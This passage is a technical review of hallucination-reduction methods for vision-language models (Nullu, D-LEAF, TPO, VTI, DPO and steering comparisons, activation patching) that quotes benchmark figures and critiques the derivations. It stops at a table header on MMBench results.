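Nullu changes the weights by −V_k V_kᵀ·W, a matrix of rank at most four. This has the same form as a very small LoRA update, but it requires no training. Like a merged LoRA update, it adds no computation when the model runs.

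The edit leaves the four directions in the hidden state itself. Each layer adds the output of its feed-forward network to the incoming hidden state, and this skip connection carries the old components forward unchanged. In the example above, the edited feed-forward network works with the projected state (0, 1), but the next layer's attention heads may still receive some of the original 3.

### What Nullu achieves

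Yang, Zheng and colleagues tested Nullu on three vision-language models. They measured CHAIR on 500 COCO images and used GPT-4V to grade answers on the 24-image LLaVA-Bench set for accuracy and detail, each out of 10.

| Model | Captions with a false object | Object mentions that are false | Accuracy grade | Detail grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20.4% → 15.2% | 7.1% → 5.3% | 5.89 → 6.53 | 5.02 → 5.59 |
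| MiniGPT-4 | 32.4% → 21.4% | 12.2% → 9.0% | 4.11 → 5.63 | 4.07 → 4.87 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 22.9% → 15.6% | 8.6% → 5.8% | 5.96 → 6.26 | 4.52 → 4.72 |

The starting rates are low because captions could have at most 64 tokens. The improvement doesn't seem to come from naming fewer objects. Nullu raised LLaVA-1.5's precision from 92.0% to 93.5% in an offline version of POPE, which checks whether the model's own captions mention certain objects. Together with the accuracy figures, this implies that both before and after the edit, the captions mentioned about 64% of the objects present. The higher grades for detail also support this conclusion.

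The edit has a less selective effect on MiniGPT-4's answers to POPE's yes/no questions. Accuracy on adversarial questions rose from 55.2% to 66.7%. The rate of yes answers fell from 97% to 79% for objects that were present, and the model's precision implies that it fell from about 87% to about 45% for absent ones. The edited model is better at telling present objects from absent ones, but it also answers yes much less often overall.

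Yang, Zheng and colleagues also report that LLaVA-1.5-7B improved across the perception and reasoning tasks in MME, including tasks that involve reading text. They suggest that Nullu's similarity to DPO may explain this.

The number of directions removed strongly affects the hallucination rate. Removing only the two that best separate hallucinated from truthful captions had almost no effect, with 20.2% of LLaVA-1.5's captions still containing a false object. The rate was 15.2% with four directions, 17.8% with eight and 17.2% with sixteen. The exact figures are uncertain, since the unmodified model's rate varied by nearly three points between repeated runs. The lowest rate in this search also appears in the main results, so the researchers may have chosen the setting on the test images.

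### What the four directions represent

To interpret the directions, Yang, Zheng and colleagues found the words whose output vectors lie closest to them. Most of these words describe position or add something to a scene, such as "nearby", "background", "another" and "left", and almost none name objects. Some of the same words become more frequent when the model describes a distorted image, so the researchers conclude that the directions capture the language prior.

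That is plausible. More specifically, the words suggest that the edit may weaken the habit of adding one more object to a description, often with phrases such as "another chair nearby" or "a table in the background". In one of the paper's examples, the original LLaVA-1.5 adds chairs, a dining table, a bowl, a clock and a person to a painting of a dog, while the edited model describes the dog's clothes and the landscape behind it.

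A further test provides less support than it seems to. The researchers took 100 captions that Nullu had corrected and computed the difference between the original and edited models' features. The part of this difference along the four directions was about ten times longer than for random vectors. But the edit removes exactly these directions, so the difference should lie partly along them whether or not they are related to hallucination.

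The result also leaves most of the difference unexplained. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 1 has a component of about √(4 ÷ 4,096) = 0.03 along any four directions. A component ten times as large, about 0.3, accounts for roughly a tenth of the squared length of the difference. The rest lies in other directions, presumably because later layers transform the effect of the edit.

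### The feature difference in the DPO gradient

The argument that Nullu resembles DPO rests on the gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how training changes the weights. Yang, Zheng and colleagues adapted it from work by Uppaal and colleagues on toxic text in language models. It replaces the whole network with a logistic model that has a single layer of trainable weights:

p(y | x) = e^(o_y·Wx) ÷ Z(x)

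Here x is a vector that represents the context so far, o_y is the output vector for the word y, and Z(x) is a sum over the vocabulary that makes the probabilities add up to one. Below, a plus marks the chosen, truthful answer and a minus marks the rejected, hallucinated one. The paper uses the plus for the hallucinated answer but puts it where the DPO formula has the answer to be made more probable. Taken literally, the paper's formula would train the model to hallucinate, and swapping the labels corrects this.

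At the start of training, the DPO loss pushes every pair with the same strength, β/2. (The paper has β, which affects only the size of the step.) The first step changes W in proportion to:

(β/2) × [gradient of log p(y₊ | x₊) − gradient of log p(y₋ | x₋)]

The log-probability of a word is o_y·Wx − log Z(x). The gradient of o_y·Wx with respect to W is the matrix o_y xᵀ. Leaving out the Z terms, the bracket becomes:

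o₊x₊ᵀ − o₋x₋ᵀ = o₊(x₊ − x₋)ᵀ + (o₊ − o₋)x₋ᵀ

The term o₊(x₊ − x₋)ᵀ contains the difference between truthful and hallucinated features, and the term (o₊ − o₋)x₋ᵀ contains the difference between the words. Yang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that DPO pushes toward eliminating the feature difference, which Nullu projects out.

The derivation leaves out the Z terms but keeps the feature difference, so its formula is only an approximation even within the one-layer model. If both words follow the same context, then x₊ = x₋ and the Z terms cancel exactly, but the feature difference is also zero. If the contexts differ, as they do once two captions have diverged, the feature difference remains but the Z terms no longer cancel.

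The conclusion is also doubtful because DPO and Nullu do different things with the feature difference. Suppose the truthful context is (0, 1) and the hallucinated one is (3, 1), so that x₊ − x₋ = (−3, 0). The feature term then adds a multiple of o₊(−3, 0) to the weights. This adds nothing to the output for the truthful context and the same multiple of −9o₊ for the hallucinated one. DPO has therefore changed how the output depends on the difference between the contexts. Nullu turns both contexts into (0, 1), so the weights must produce the same output for both.

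In this model, DPO cannot eliminate the feature difference, because training changes W but not x. In a real network, training also changes the earlier layers that produce x. This could make the features more or less alike, and the derivation doesn't show which.

### D-LEAF's theorem

In *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument for D-LEAF, a method that changes attention inside a vision-language model as it runs. D-LEAF measures how widely each layer spreads its attention over the image. If a layer's attention is more spread out than that of the most focused layer so far, D-LEAF blends the attention of the heads that attend least to the image with that of the head that attends to it most. This lowered the share of LLaVA's captions with a false object from 47.1% to 23.4%.

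*D-LEAF* repeats the gradient from *Nullu* in its theorem, including the swapped labels. It then states that its method moves the model's features closer to the truthful ones, and concludes that the method and DPO follow the same descent direction.

The gradient formula doesn't imply this. D-LEAF chooses heads by how much they attend to the image, without using a truthful answer, so experiments would have to show whether it brings the features closer to truthful ones. Even if it does, D-LEAF and DPO could both reduce the distance while moving the features in different directions. Almost any method that corrects a hallucination would fit the theorem's description, including many that have little in common with DPO. D-LEAF's results are good evidence that the method works, but the theorem does little to explain why.

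### The case that DPO acts like one steering direction

A different argument starts from DPO and asks whether training itself amounts to steering. Raina and colleagues made it for text-only language models in *D-STEER* (2025), and Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, set out its main steps. Suppose two answers are identical up to some point and then continue with different words. At that point, with h(x) for the decoder's final hidden state:

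log p(y₊ | x) − log p(y₋ | x) = h(x)·(o₊ − o₋)

This is exact, because both words follow the same context and the normalising terms cancel. The most direct way to widen the gap is to move h(x) along o₊ − o₋. If the directions for many preference pairs are similar, training may shift every hidden state in roughly the same way:

h_DPO(x) ≈ h₀(x) + αd

This is the formula for steering. But Jafari and colleagues point out that the exact identity doesn't guarantee a common direction, since o₊ − o₋ changes with every pair of words. The fixed d also depends on treating the network as linear for small changes. For whole answers, the identity holds only at the point where the two answers first diverge, because their contexts differ after that.

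If preference fine-tuning only added a fixed vector αd to the final hidden state of a vision-language model, it would change the score of each word y by α(o_y·d), whatever the image shows. If this lowered the score of "mouse" by 1.1 relative to "cup", the odds of "mouse" against "cup" would fall to a third of their previous value for every image, including those with a real mouse. The model would be less likely to say "mouse" but no better at recognising mice. A fixed shift in an earlier layer could be more selective, because later layers combine it with information about the image.

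MetaSteer's experiments suggest that a single direction suits some behaviours better than others. MetaSteer trains low-rank adapters in the attention heads with the DPO loss. For 150 concepts in six text-only models, Jafari and colleagues compared the average shift that the adapters caused with an ordinary steering vector for the same concept. The two were more similar for broad changes, such as switching to another language or output format, than for changes that depend on context, such as how to frame an argument. Avoiding hallucinations seems to belong with the context-dependent changes, since the right word depends on the image. But a low similarity doesn't rule out that some other fixed direction would work.

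A DPO-style loss can train either a weight update or a fixed steering vector. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) uses such a loss to learn a steering vector for text-only models. Comparing the two after training on the same pairs of image descriptions could show how much the input-dependent part of the weight update contributes.

### When a change to the hidden states can replace a change to the weights

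Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work out when steering can reproduce fine-tuning. For a single matrix, changing the weights by ΔW has the same effect on the output as changing the input by Δh if:

W·Δh = ΔW·h

The same analysis extends to the feed-forward networks in most current language models, which multiply two transformed copies of the input together, one of them after a non-linear function, and pass the result m through an output matrix W_d. For small changes, steering the input and changing the weights have effects of the same form, except that fine-tuning also changes W_d, which adds the term ΔW_d·m. Steering after the feed-forward network can supply this term. The equivalence is first-order, meaning it ignores errors that grow with the square of the change.

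The matching condition contains h, so the required Δh usually differs between inputs, as it did for halving in the two-dimensional example. Adila and colleagues therefore let their steering depend on the hidden state, for example through a small low-rank matrix. Their result shows that changes to hidden states can be as flexible as changes to weights, but it doesn't show that a fixed vector such as VTI's can replace fine-tuning.

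Where the change is made also matters. In one of the models Adila and colleagues examined, the output of the feed-forward network made up only 40% to 70% of the size of a layer's total output, and the rest came through the skip connection. Steering after the skip connection affects both parts. Learned, input-dependent steering at this point came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on average, while training 0.04% as many parameters. All of these experiments used text-only models.

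Even flexible steering differs from a weight update in some ways. If a layer computes x + F(x), where F is the feed-forward network, retraining the output weights of F changes F(x) but leaves x unchanged. Steering with a linear change after the skip connection acts on the sum, so it changes x and F(x) together. Training both kinds of change at once improved results by up to 3.8% over either alone, provided that a constraint kept them from learning the same thing.

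Xu and colleagues found another similarity in two text-only models. They trained steering vectors, LoRA updates and ordinary weight updates to favour a given concept, then varied the strength of each. In all three cases, the preference for the concept rose in proportion to strength and then levelled off, while the probability of a coherent, relevant answer was highest near zero strength and fell as strength grew. This suggests that a strong weight update and a strong steering vector carry similar risks, although two changes with similar curves can affect quite different inputs.

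### How many directions preference training uses

If DPO amounted to adding one direction, one might expect its weight updates to be dominated by one direction too. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, examined this in text-only models. They broke LoRA updates into their singular directions and computed an effective rank from the singular values σ:

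pᵢ = σᵢ ÷ (sum of all σ)

effective rank = e^(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

An update's effective rank is 1 if a single direction accounts for all of it and 64 if 64 directions are equally strong. In a preference-training run of Qwen2.5-0.5B with LoRA of rank 64, the update stayed spread over many directions. The median effective rank across the model's weight matrices was 43.6 at step 31, 41.5 at step 93, 42.6 at step 217 and 42.0 at the end of the run, step 837.

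These figures come from a single run of a very small model on synthetic preferences, and the paper doesn't state which training algorithm was used. Effective rank also gives considerable weight to a long tail of weak directions. By the end of the run, the largest singular values were about 0.017, 0.007 and 0.006, so one direction did stand out. A similar pattern of a few strong directions and a persistent tail appeared in 12 further combinations of model, algorithm and data.

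The updates from two DPO runs were split into the 16 strongest directions and the remaining 48, and each part was loaded into the original model separately. The weaker directions barely changed the model's behaviour. The 16 strongest changed it a great deal but didn't reproduce the trained model. In one run, accuracy on tasks like those in training was 16.1% before training, 22.6% with the whole update, 15.7% with the weaker directions and 0.7% with the strongest ones. If 16 directions per weight matrix can't reproduce the benefit of training in this run, a single direction is unlikely to.

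This is fairly strong evidence against a literal reading of the claim that DPO learns one direction. It doesn't rule out a weaker version, because the rank of a weight update and the variety of its effects on hidden states are different things. Any hidden state h can be written as the average state h̄ plus a deviation, so the effect of an update is:

ΔW·h = ΔW·h̄ + ΔW·(h − h̄)

The term ΔW·h̄, where h̄ is the mean hidden state, is the same for every input, so it acts exactly like a steering vector. Only the remaining term, ΔW·(h − h̄), depends on the input. For example, if ΔW is 0.1 times the 2×2 identity matrix, it has full rank, but it shifts the states (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5) almost identically, by (1, 0.05) and (1, −0.05). If hidden states have a large component in common, even an update with an effective rank of 42 could act much like a fixed vector on ordinary inputs.

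To test whether a steering vector could replace preference training in a vision-language model, one could run the same images and captions through the model before and after training and subtract the hidden states. If nearly all the differences at a layer point the same way and have similar lengths, a steering vector could replace most of the update's effect there. If they vary with the image, training has changed something that a fixed vector cannot reproduce at that layer.

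## Measurements inside the model before and after each method

The most direct comparison would train one copy of a vision-language model on preference pairs, steer another copy, and record the same internal quantity in both. Five studies come close, but none does exactly this. Two measure vision-language models after preference training, one measures a steered model, one traces hallucinations through existing models, and one examines preference training in text-only models.

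### Attention to the image

If the decoder hallucinates because its attention heads put too little weight on the image, a method that reduces hallucination might increase that weight.

*Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces TPO, a form of preference training designed to make answers depend more on the image. TPO changes the decoder's weights and keeps the vision encoder frozen. It trains on about 5,000 of RLHF-V's preference pairs, without the labels that mark the corrected segments.

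TPO adds noise to each training image and measures how much each token depends on the clean version:

s = logit of the token given the image − logit of the token given the noisy image

A logit is the raw score that the decoder computes for a token before it converts all the scores into probabilities. TPO then turns s into a reward c:

c = 0.5 + σ(s) for a token in the chosen answer

c = 1.5 − σ(s) for a token in the rejected answer

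A token that doesn't depend on the image has s = 0 and c = 1 in both the chosen and the rejected answer. When s = 2, c is 1.38 in the chosen answer and 0.62 in the rejected one. For each token, TPO adds log(c ÷ c_ref) to the log-ratio in the DPO loss, where c_ref is the reward under the reference model. The loss decreases when c rises in the chosen answer or falls in the rejected one, so training pushes s upwards in both.

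On MMHal-Bench, the total attention weight from LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers to the image was 0.14 before TPO and 0.17 after. Liu, Ye and colleagues found a shift in the same direction with VTI, which changes hidden states but not the model's weights. When they added the text vector, generated tokens attended less to text and more to the image.

The two results are hard to compare because the studies averaged attention over different answers. Gu and colleagues also give no attention figure for ordinary DPO, so the increase may come from preference training in general rather than from the reward for depending on the image. Shorter answers also raise the image's share of attention by themselves, because they leave less earlier text to attend to. Even the share of 0.17 is small. In a sequence with 576 image patches and 100 text tokens, for example, evenly spread attention would give the image 0.85.

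### Why attention is weak evidence

An attention weight determines how much of a token's information a head passes on, but not what that information does to the answer. The head's output is a weighted sum:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Here aᵢ is the attention weight on token i, and vᵢ is a vector that the head computes from that token's hidden state. If the image tokens have a total weight of 0.17 and their vectors would raise the logit of "cup" by 0.5 at full weight, they contribute 0.085. An earlier word with a weight of only 0.05 contributes 0.2 if its vector would raise the logit by 4 at full weight. Later layers can strengthen or cancel either contribution.

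The decoder can also attend to the right part of the image and misidentify what is there. If it writes "mouse" because of a small grey shape beside the laptop, more attention to that shape could make the error more likely. Gu and colleagues show such a case, in which tokens of a wrong answer, including those for a hallucinated USB item, have high attention weights on the image.

A stronger test is to change the image and check whether the output changes, which is how TPO computes its score s. Gu and colleagues computed s for the reference answers in MMHal-Bench. After training, the average had risen from 1.83 to 5.72 for nouns and adjectives and from 0.90 to 4.87 for all other tokens.

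These increases are large, but TPO trains the model to increase this score. They are also oddly similar across types of words. Words such as "the" and "is" should depend much less on the picture than "red" or "cup", yet their scores rose by 3.97, slightly more than the 3.89 for nouns and adjectives. In the model's own answers, nouns and adjectives gained more (4.19 against 3.76), but the answers had changed between the two measurements.

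One possible explanation is that the score uses raw logits. If the decoder adds 4 to the logit of every word in its vocabulary whenever the image is clean, s rises by 4 for every token while all the probabilities stay the same. The figures look much as they would if this had happened, but they don't prove it. The rewards for rejected answers also approached their minimum during training, which means that s rose for those tokens, including the false ones. A high score therefore doesn't distinguish a true word from a hallucinated one.

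Behavioural tests give somewhat better evidence. HallusionBench includes questions about images that people have edited so that the usual answer is wrong. Gu and colleagues also trained a version of TPO with the rewards reversed, which discourages the model from relying on the image.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | HallusionBench, original images | HallusionBench, edited images |
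|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 61.5% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| DPO | 58.3% | 37.4% | 37.2% |
| TPO | 51.0% | 41.8% | 48.4% |
| TPO with reversed rewards | 64.6% | 42.4% | 45.6% |

TPO improved accuracy only on the edited images, as expected if the model now relied more on visual input. But reversing the rewards still produced more than half of that gain, so much of it must have another cause. The MMHal-Bench results support TPO's explanation better, since reversing the rewards produced 13 more hallucinated answers out of 96. TPO's advantage over DPO is larger on the newer Qwen2-VL-7B, where 28.1% of answers contained a hallucination after DPO and 18.8% after TPO. Neither method changed that model's scores on AMBER's yes/no questions.

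### The stability and content of visual features

VTI also changes hidden states inside the encoder, and Liu, Ye and colleagues checked whether this makes the visual features more stable. They disturbed images with random masks, blur, random noise, brightness changes and elastic distortion, which bends the picture slightly. For each kind, they measured how much the features varied across 100 disturbed copies of an image. Adding the visual vectors lowered the variance under all five. The vectors came only from masked images, so the effect extends beyond the kind of disturbance used to construct them.

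Lower variance alone doesn't mean better features, though, because steering may also shrink the differences between images. Dividing the variation among disturbed copies of one image by the variation among different images would give a better measure of stability.

Liu, Ye and colleagues tested for lost information with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on frozen features. The probe's accuracy was only about 62% on features averaged over noisy copies of an image. VTI's vectors reduced feature variance with little loss of accuracy at several steering strengths, so the lower variance is unlikely to come only from erasing image content.

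Part of this result follows from the mathematics of a linear probe, however. A probe computes w·h + b for each class, where h is the feature vector and w and b are learned. If steering adds αd to h, the result is:

w·(h + αd) + b = w·h + (b + αw·d)

The added term is the same for every image, so a probe trained on steered features can absorb it into b. Adding a fixed vector to the last layer therefore doesn't reduce the probe's accuracy, even if the vector's direction is random. The test is informative only because VTI also adds vectors to earlier layers, and the non-linear computation after those layers could destroy information.

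The low accuracy for plain averaging suggests that averaged features hold less information about the picture. Yet averaging had reduced hallucinations in Liu, Ye and colleagues' first experiments, so a model can apparently hallucinate less even with less visual information. Classifying whole pictures is also a coarse test, because a classifier may recognise an office without detecting whether there is a mouse on the desk. Probing each patch separately would give a measurement more relevant to hallucinated objects.

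### What preference training does to the vision encoder

Preference training can improve the encoder only if the researchers let it change the encoder's weights. Song, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, did so and then examined the encoder on its own. (RL stands for reinforcement learning, under which they include DPO, and SFT for supervised fine-tuning, which is ordinary training on good answers. MLLMs are multimodal large language models.)

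Their main experiment has four steps:

1. Connect an encoder from the SigLIP2 family, which resembles CLIP, to a Qwen2.5 language model and train the combination on 3.2 million instruction examples.
2. Train one copy further with DPO on 20,000 preference pairs, and another with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers from the same pairs. Both runs update all the parameters, including the encoder's.
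3. Detach the encoder and the projector from the language model and freeze them.
4. Train a linear probe on their features to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into categories.

The encoder from the DPO run did better in every combination of encoder and language model. It led by 1.83 percentage points for a 400-million-parameter encoder trained with a 3-billion-parameter language model, and by 1.96 points for the smaller SigLIP2-L encoder with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model.

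To test finer detail, Song and colleagues trained a small network on ADE20K, a labeled image dataset, to identify the kind of object in each patch of an image. DPO was ahead for all six encoders they tried, with a lead of 1.08 points for CLIP-L/14 at 336 pixels, the type of encoder in LLaVA-1.5.

Both probes were also repeated with other training methods, MPO and GRPO. MPO combines the DPO loss with supervised fine-tuning and a loss for classifying answers as good or bad. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt.

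| Model | Further training | ImageNet accuracy | Patch labelling, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with SigLIP2-L | Supervised | 48.5% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with SigLIP2-L | DPO | 50.5% | 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with SigLIP2-L | MPO | 50.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Supervised | 52.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | GRPO | 53.9% | 35.5% |

The gains were consistent but small. The size of the language model made a bigger difference. After DPO, the 400-million-parameter encoder scored 4.4 points higher on ImageNet when trained with a 7-billion-parameter language model than with a 0.5-billion-parameter one.

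These are all advantages over supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show whether DPO improved the encoder it started from. Both kinds of training might have made the encoder worse at ImageNet, with DPO doing less damage. However, when Song and colleagues varied the training data from 3,000 to 40,000 examples, the encoder's ImageNet accuracy improved with more data under DPO but not under supervised fine-tuning. This counts against that explanation, because more data shouldn't help if DPO only damages the encoder more slowly.

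In another experiment, they compared the trained encoders with the original ones. They froze each encoder, connected it to a new language model, trained the combination and averaged its scores on 16 visual question answering tests.

| Encoder | Original | After supervised training only | After supervised training and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, 400 million parameters | 50.9 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| SigLIP2, 400 million parameters | 52.4 | 54.6 | 55.6 |
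| SigLIP2, 1 billion parameters | 53.9 | 55.4 | 56.7 |
| CLIP-L | 46.3 | not given | 49.5 |

The trained encoders are clearly more useful to a new language model. But before the final 20,000 examples, they had been trained on 3 million instruction examples that the original encoders had not seen. Supervised training alone accounts for more than half of the improvement in the three SigLIP rows, and replacing its last stage with DPO adds between 1.0 and 1.3 points. An encoder taken out just before that last stage would show how much the preference pairs themselves contribute, but the comparison does not include one.

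Song and colleagues suggest that DPO helps because it compares two answers. They computed how strongly each part of an image would change under one training step. In one example, both answers correctly say yes when asked whether the window has curtains, but one describes a floral pattern and the other plain white curtains. The change from DPO was concentrated on the relevant part of the image, while the change from supervised fine-tuning was more scattered. The DPO loss would be expected to produce this result because the shared opening of the two answers cancels.

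The explanation may apply less well to long descriptions. For prompts such as "Describe the photo in detail", the signals from both kinds of training were spread similarly over the whole image. CHAIR and Object HalBench rely on these prompts, and preference training has reduced hallucinations most on them.

A better encoder doesn't guarantee a large drop in hallucinations. With the 1.5-billion-parameter language model, F1 on POPE was 86.5 after supervised fine-tuning and 86.6 after DPO. Precision rose from 92.9% to 94.5% while recall fell from 81.0% to 80.0%, so the model had mainly become slightly less likely to answer "yes". The 0.5-billion-parameter version improved on both precision and recall, and its F1 rose from 84.4 to 87.5. Because DPO changed the encoder and the language model together, these scores don't show how much each contributed. Putting the old encoder back into the trained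 model would help measure this, though the new language model might not work well with the old features.

Song and colleagues' training pairs came from a dataset built to improve reasoning, not to correct hallucinations. Their finding also does not apply to recipes that freeze the encoder. Gu and colleagues froze it for TPO, and Song and colleagues report that LLaVA-RLHF's published code freezes it too. TPO updates only the language model, so the decoder receives the same visual features before and after training. If 15% of those features were unstable before training, they are just as unstable afterwards, and any improvement must come from how the decoder uses them. By contrast, VTI's encoder vectors change these features.

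### Tracing a hallucination through the decoder

Probes reveal what information the features contain, but not whether the model uses it. Activation patching tests this by copying hidden states from one run of the model into another. Liu, Zhong and colleagues applied it to five vision-language models, using 1,000 adversarial POPE questions for each. For each question, they ran the model three times:

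1. The clean run uses the original image.
2. The corrupted run adds so much noise to the visual tokens that the model's accuracy falls to chance.
3. The patched run repeats the corrupted run, but restores the output of one component to its value from the clean run.

A component here is the attention part or the feed-forward part of one layer. In each run, the researchers recorded Δ, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the incorrect one. The component's indirect effect is:

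indirect effect = Δ in the patched run − Δ in the corrupted run

Suppose Δ is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. If restoring one component raises Δ to 1.2, the indirect effect is 1.2, or 40% of the drop caused by the noise.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues then compared questions where the model correctly said that an object was absent with questions where it hallucinated the object. They assigned components with a larger effect on correct answers to a grounding pathway, and those with a larger effect on hallucinated answers to a hallucination pathway. In Llama-3.2-Vision, the strongest grounding component was one of the cross-attention layers that bring in the image, which suggests that the method finds the right kind of component. Grounding components were mostly in the middle and later layers, while hallucination components were more common in early layers and at both ends of the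 network.

These pathways include a large share of each model's components, so they are not small, isolated circuits. LLaVA-v1.6-7B has 32 layers and therefore 64 components. Of these, 48 met the criteria, 18 for grounding and 30 for hallucination. In the other models, between about a third and a half of the components met them.

The components within each pathway are also redundant. Restoring a whole pathway at once had, on average, only 32% of the summed effect of restoring its components individually. Weakening a single component may therefore achieve little, because others carry the same signal. This could be one reason VTI and Nullu both intervene in many layers.

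In all five models, the average effect of the grounding components was positive on correct answers (+0.13 to +1.59) and negative on hallucinated answers (−1.08 to −0.07). Liu, Zhong and colleagues conclude from this that the prior distorts the components that carry visual evidence.

Part of the reversal follows from how they measured it. They selected the grounding components for having a larger effect on correct answers, so a smaller effect on hallucinated ones was to be expected. The clean run of a hallucinated answer also favours the wrong answer by definition, so restoring hidden states from that run will tend to move the corrupted model towards the same mistake. The effect is still informative because it isn't zero. If the decoder had made no use of the image, restoring components that carry visual information should have made little difference. In these cases, processing the real image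 seems to contribute to the false "yes", which is another reason to doubt that more attention to the image would always help.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues then weakened the hallucination pathway by multiplying the output of its components by a factor below one. This reduced object hallucinations by up to 76%, while accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points. Two methods that used a fixed direction worked less well on the same components. One projected out the average difference between hallucinated and correct states, and the other added a direction learned by a probe.

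The scaling that worked best could be built into the weights, like the halving in the two-dimensional example. But it involves no preference training, so it doesn't show whether DPO weakens the same components. Patching a model before and after DPO could test this. If training mainly makes the model cautious, it should favour the false answer less even though the grounding components still push towards that answer. If training improves the use of the image, those components should push towards the correct answer in more cases.

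### What preference training changes in text-only models

Activation patching finds where a change matters but doesn't describe what the change means, which sparse autoencoders can help do. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers can then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. For instance, one feature might respond to bulleted lists and another to statements about honesty.

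Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, used such features to study preference training in two text-only models, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They left the original weights frozen and trained an adapter that changes the hidden state x at one layer:

u = W·x + b

vᵢ = sign(uᵢ) × max(0, |uᵢ| − τᵢ)

x′ = x + D(v)

W, b and the thresholds τ are learned, and D is the autoencoder's decoder, which turns feature changes back into a hidden state. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.8 strengthens a feature by 0.3, −0.8 weakens it by 0.3, and a value of 0.3 leaves it unchanged. The method alters hidden states, as steering does, but it learns from preference pairs, as preference fine-tuning does, and its changes depend on the input.

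The adapter was trained on general-purpose preference data with SimPO, a variation on DPO that needs no reference model. Ferrao and colleagues then used an automated classifier to sort the features into categories, including alignment (ideas such as ethics, safety and honesty) and style (formatting and punctuation). In the 2-billion-parameter model, style features rose from about 19% to 50% of active features, while alignment features fell from 23% to 13%. The larger model changed in the same way.

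To find out which changes mattered, they switched off the adapter's effect on one category at a time and measured the preference loss again.

| Model | No adapter | Full adapter | Without alignment changes | Without style changes | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.99 | 2.58 | 2.63 | 5.12 | 5.45 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.09 | 2.46 | 2.67 | 3.21 | 4.10 |

In the smaller model, removing the style changes undid more than half of the improvement, while removing the alignment changes undid about 1%. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the model learned to treat good presentation as a sign of quality. The evidence from the larger model is weaker, because removing the style changes undid only about a fifth of the improvement. Removing both categories undid far more than the sum of their separate effects, so each could partly replace the other.

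The adapter is also an imperfect stand-in for ordinary preference training. The larger model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 75.7% to zero with the adapter but rose slightly with full SimPO fine-tuning, so the adapter must have changed something that fine-tuning did not.

Even so, the result fits the idea that vision-language models learn less from other authors' texts because those texts differ in style. One could test this directly by training a vision-language model on each kind of pair and comparing how much its style features and visual features change.

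Ferrao and colleagues also tried replacing the adapter with static steering vectors, but these did not reduce the preference loss enough. This agrees with Jafari and colleagues' finding that a single direction works less well for context-dependent behaviour.

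## Tests of general ability after preference training

Preference training can make a model hallucinate less but also make it less useful. The model may leave out true details, do worse at tasks mostly unrelated to hallucination, or write in a different style or at a different length. Researchers call a loss of general ability from such training an alignment tax. Xiao and colleagues conclude that HSA-DPO, their severity-weighted form of DPO, doesn't cause one.

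### HSA-DPO and the alignment tax

Their conclusion rests on LLaVA-1.5's gains on MMHal-Bench and LLaVA-Bench. MMHal-Bench tests for hallucination, so the only real evidence about general ability is the score on LLaVA-Bench's 60 varied questions, which rose from 72.5 to 80.5. Neither benchmark measures how many true details an answer leaves out, as AMBER does with its coverage score.

| Model and training | AMBER, answers with a hallucination | AMBER coverage | LLaVA-Bench |
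|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, unmodified | 36.4% | 51.0% | 72.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, plain DPO | 15.5% | 47.8% | 79.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, HSA-DPO | 13.4% | 47.3% | 80.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, coarse GPT-4V feedback | 27.3% | 53.6% | not given |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, unmodified | 31.0% | 53.2% | 79.8 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, HSA-DPO | 19.0% | 52.4% | 82.4 |
| RLHF-V | 25.1% | 46.1% | 59.7 |

HSA-DPO lowered LLaVA-1.5's coverage by 3.7 points, so the trained model names about 7% fewer real objects than the original. Plain DPO on the same pairs lowers coverage nearly as much, so the severity weight isn't the main cause. With coarse feedback, coverage rises to 53.6%, but twice as many answers contain a hallucination. That version might be better for a full inventory of a scene, but HSA-DPO would be better for someone who will act on each statement. Qwen-VL-Chat lost only 0.8 points of coverage while its hallucination rate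 fell by 12 points, so a large loss of detail isn't inevitable.

The loss for LLaVA-1.5 may be a little larger than the table shows. The AMBER figures for the unmodified model match those that Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) give for the 7-billion-parameter version in *DA-DPO*, but Yu, Xu and colleagues list HSA-DPO among the 13-billion-parameter models. For the unmodified 13B model, they report coverage of 51.9% and a hallucination rate of 31.8%. Against that baseline, HSA-DPO lowers coverage by 4.6 points and the hallucination rate by 18 points instead of 23.

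RLHF-V has almost the same coverage as HSA-DPO, but its LLaVA-Bench score is 20 points lower. RLHF-V started from Muffin, and Xiao and colleagues give no score for unmodified Muffin, so the low score may come from the base model rather than from greater damage by training on human corrections.

After HSA-DPO, the model describes slightly less of the image. One test of 60 questions is too narrow to rule out other losses.

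### Missing details and lost skills

Coverage and general ability don't always change together. Yu, Xu and colleagues compared several trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER and on MMBench, a multiple-choice test of visual understanding available in English and Chinese.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER, answers with a hallucination | AMBER coverage | MMBench, English | MMBench, Chinese |
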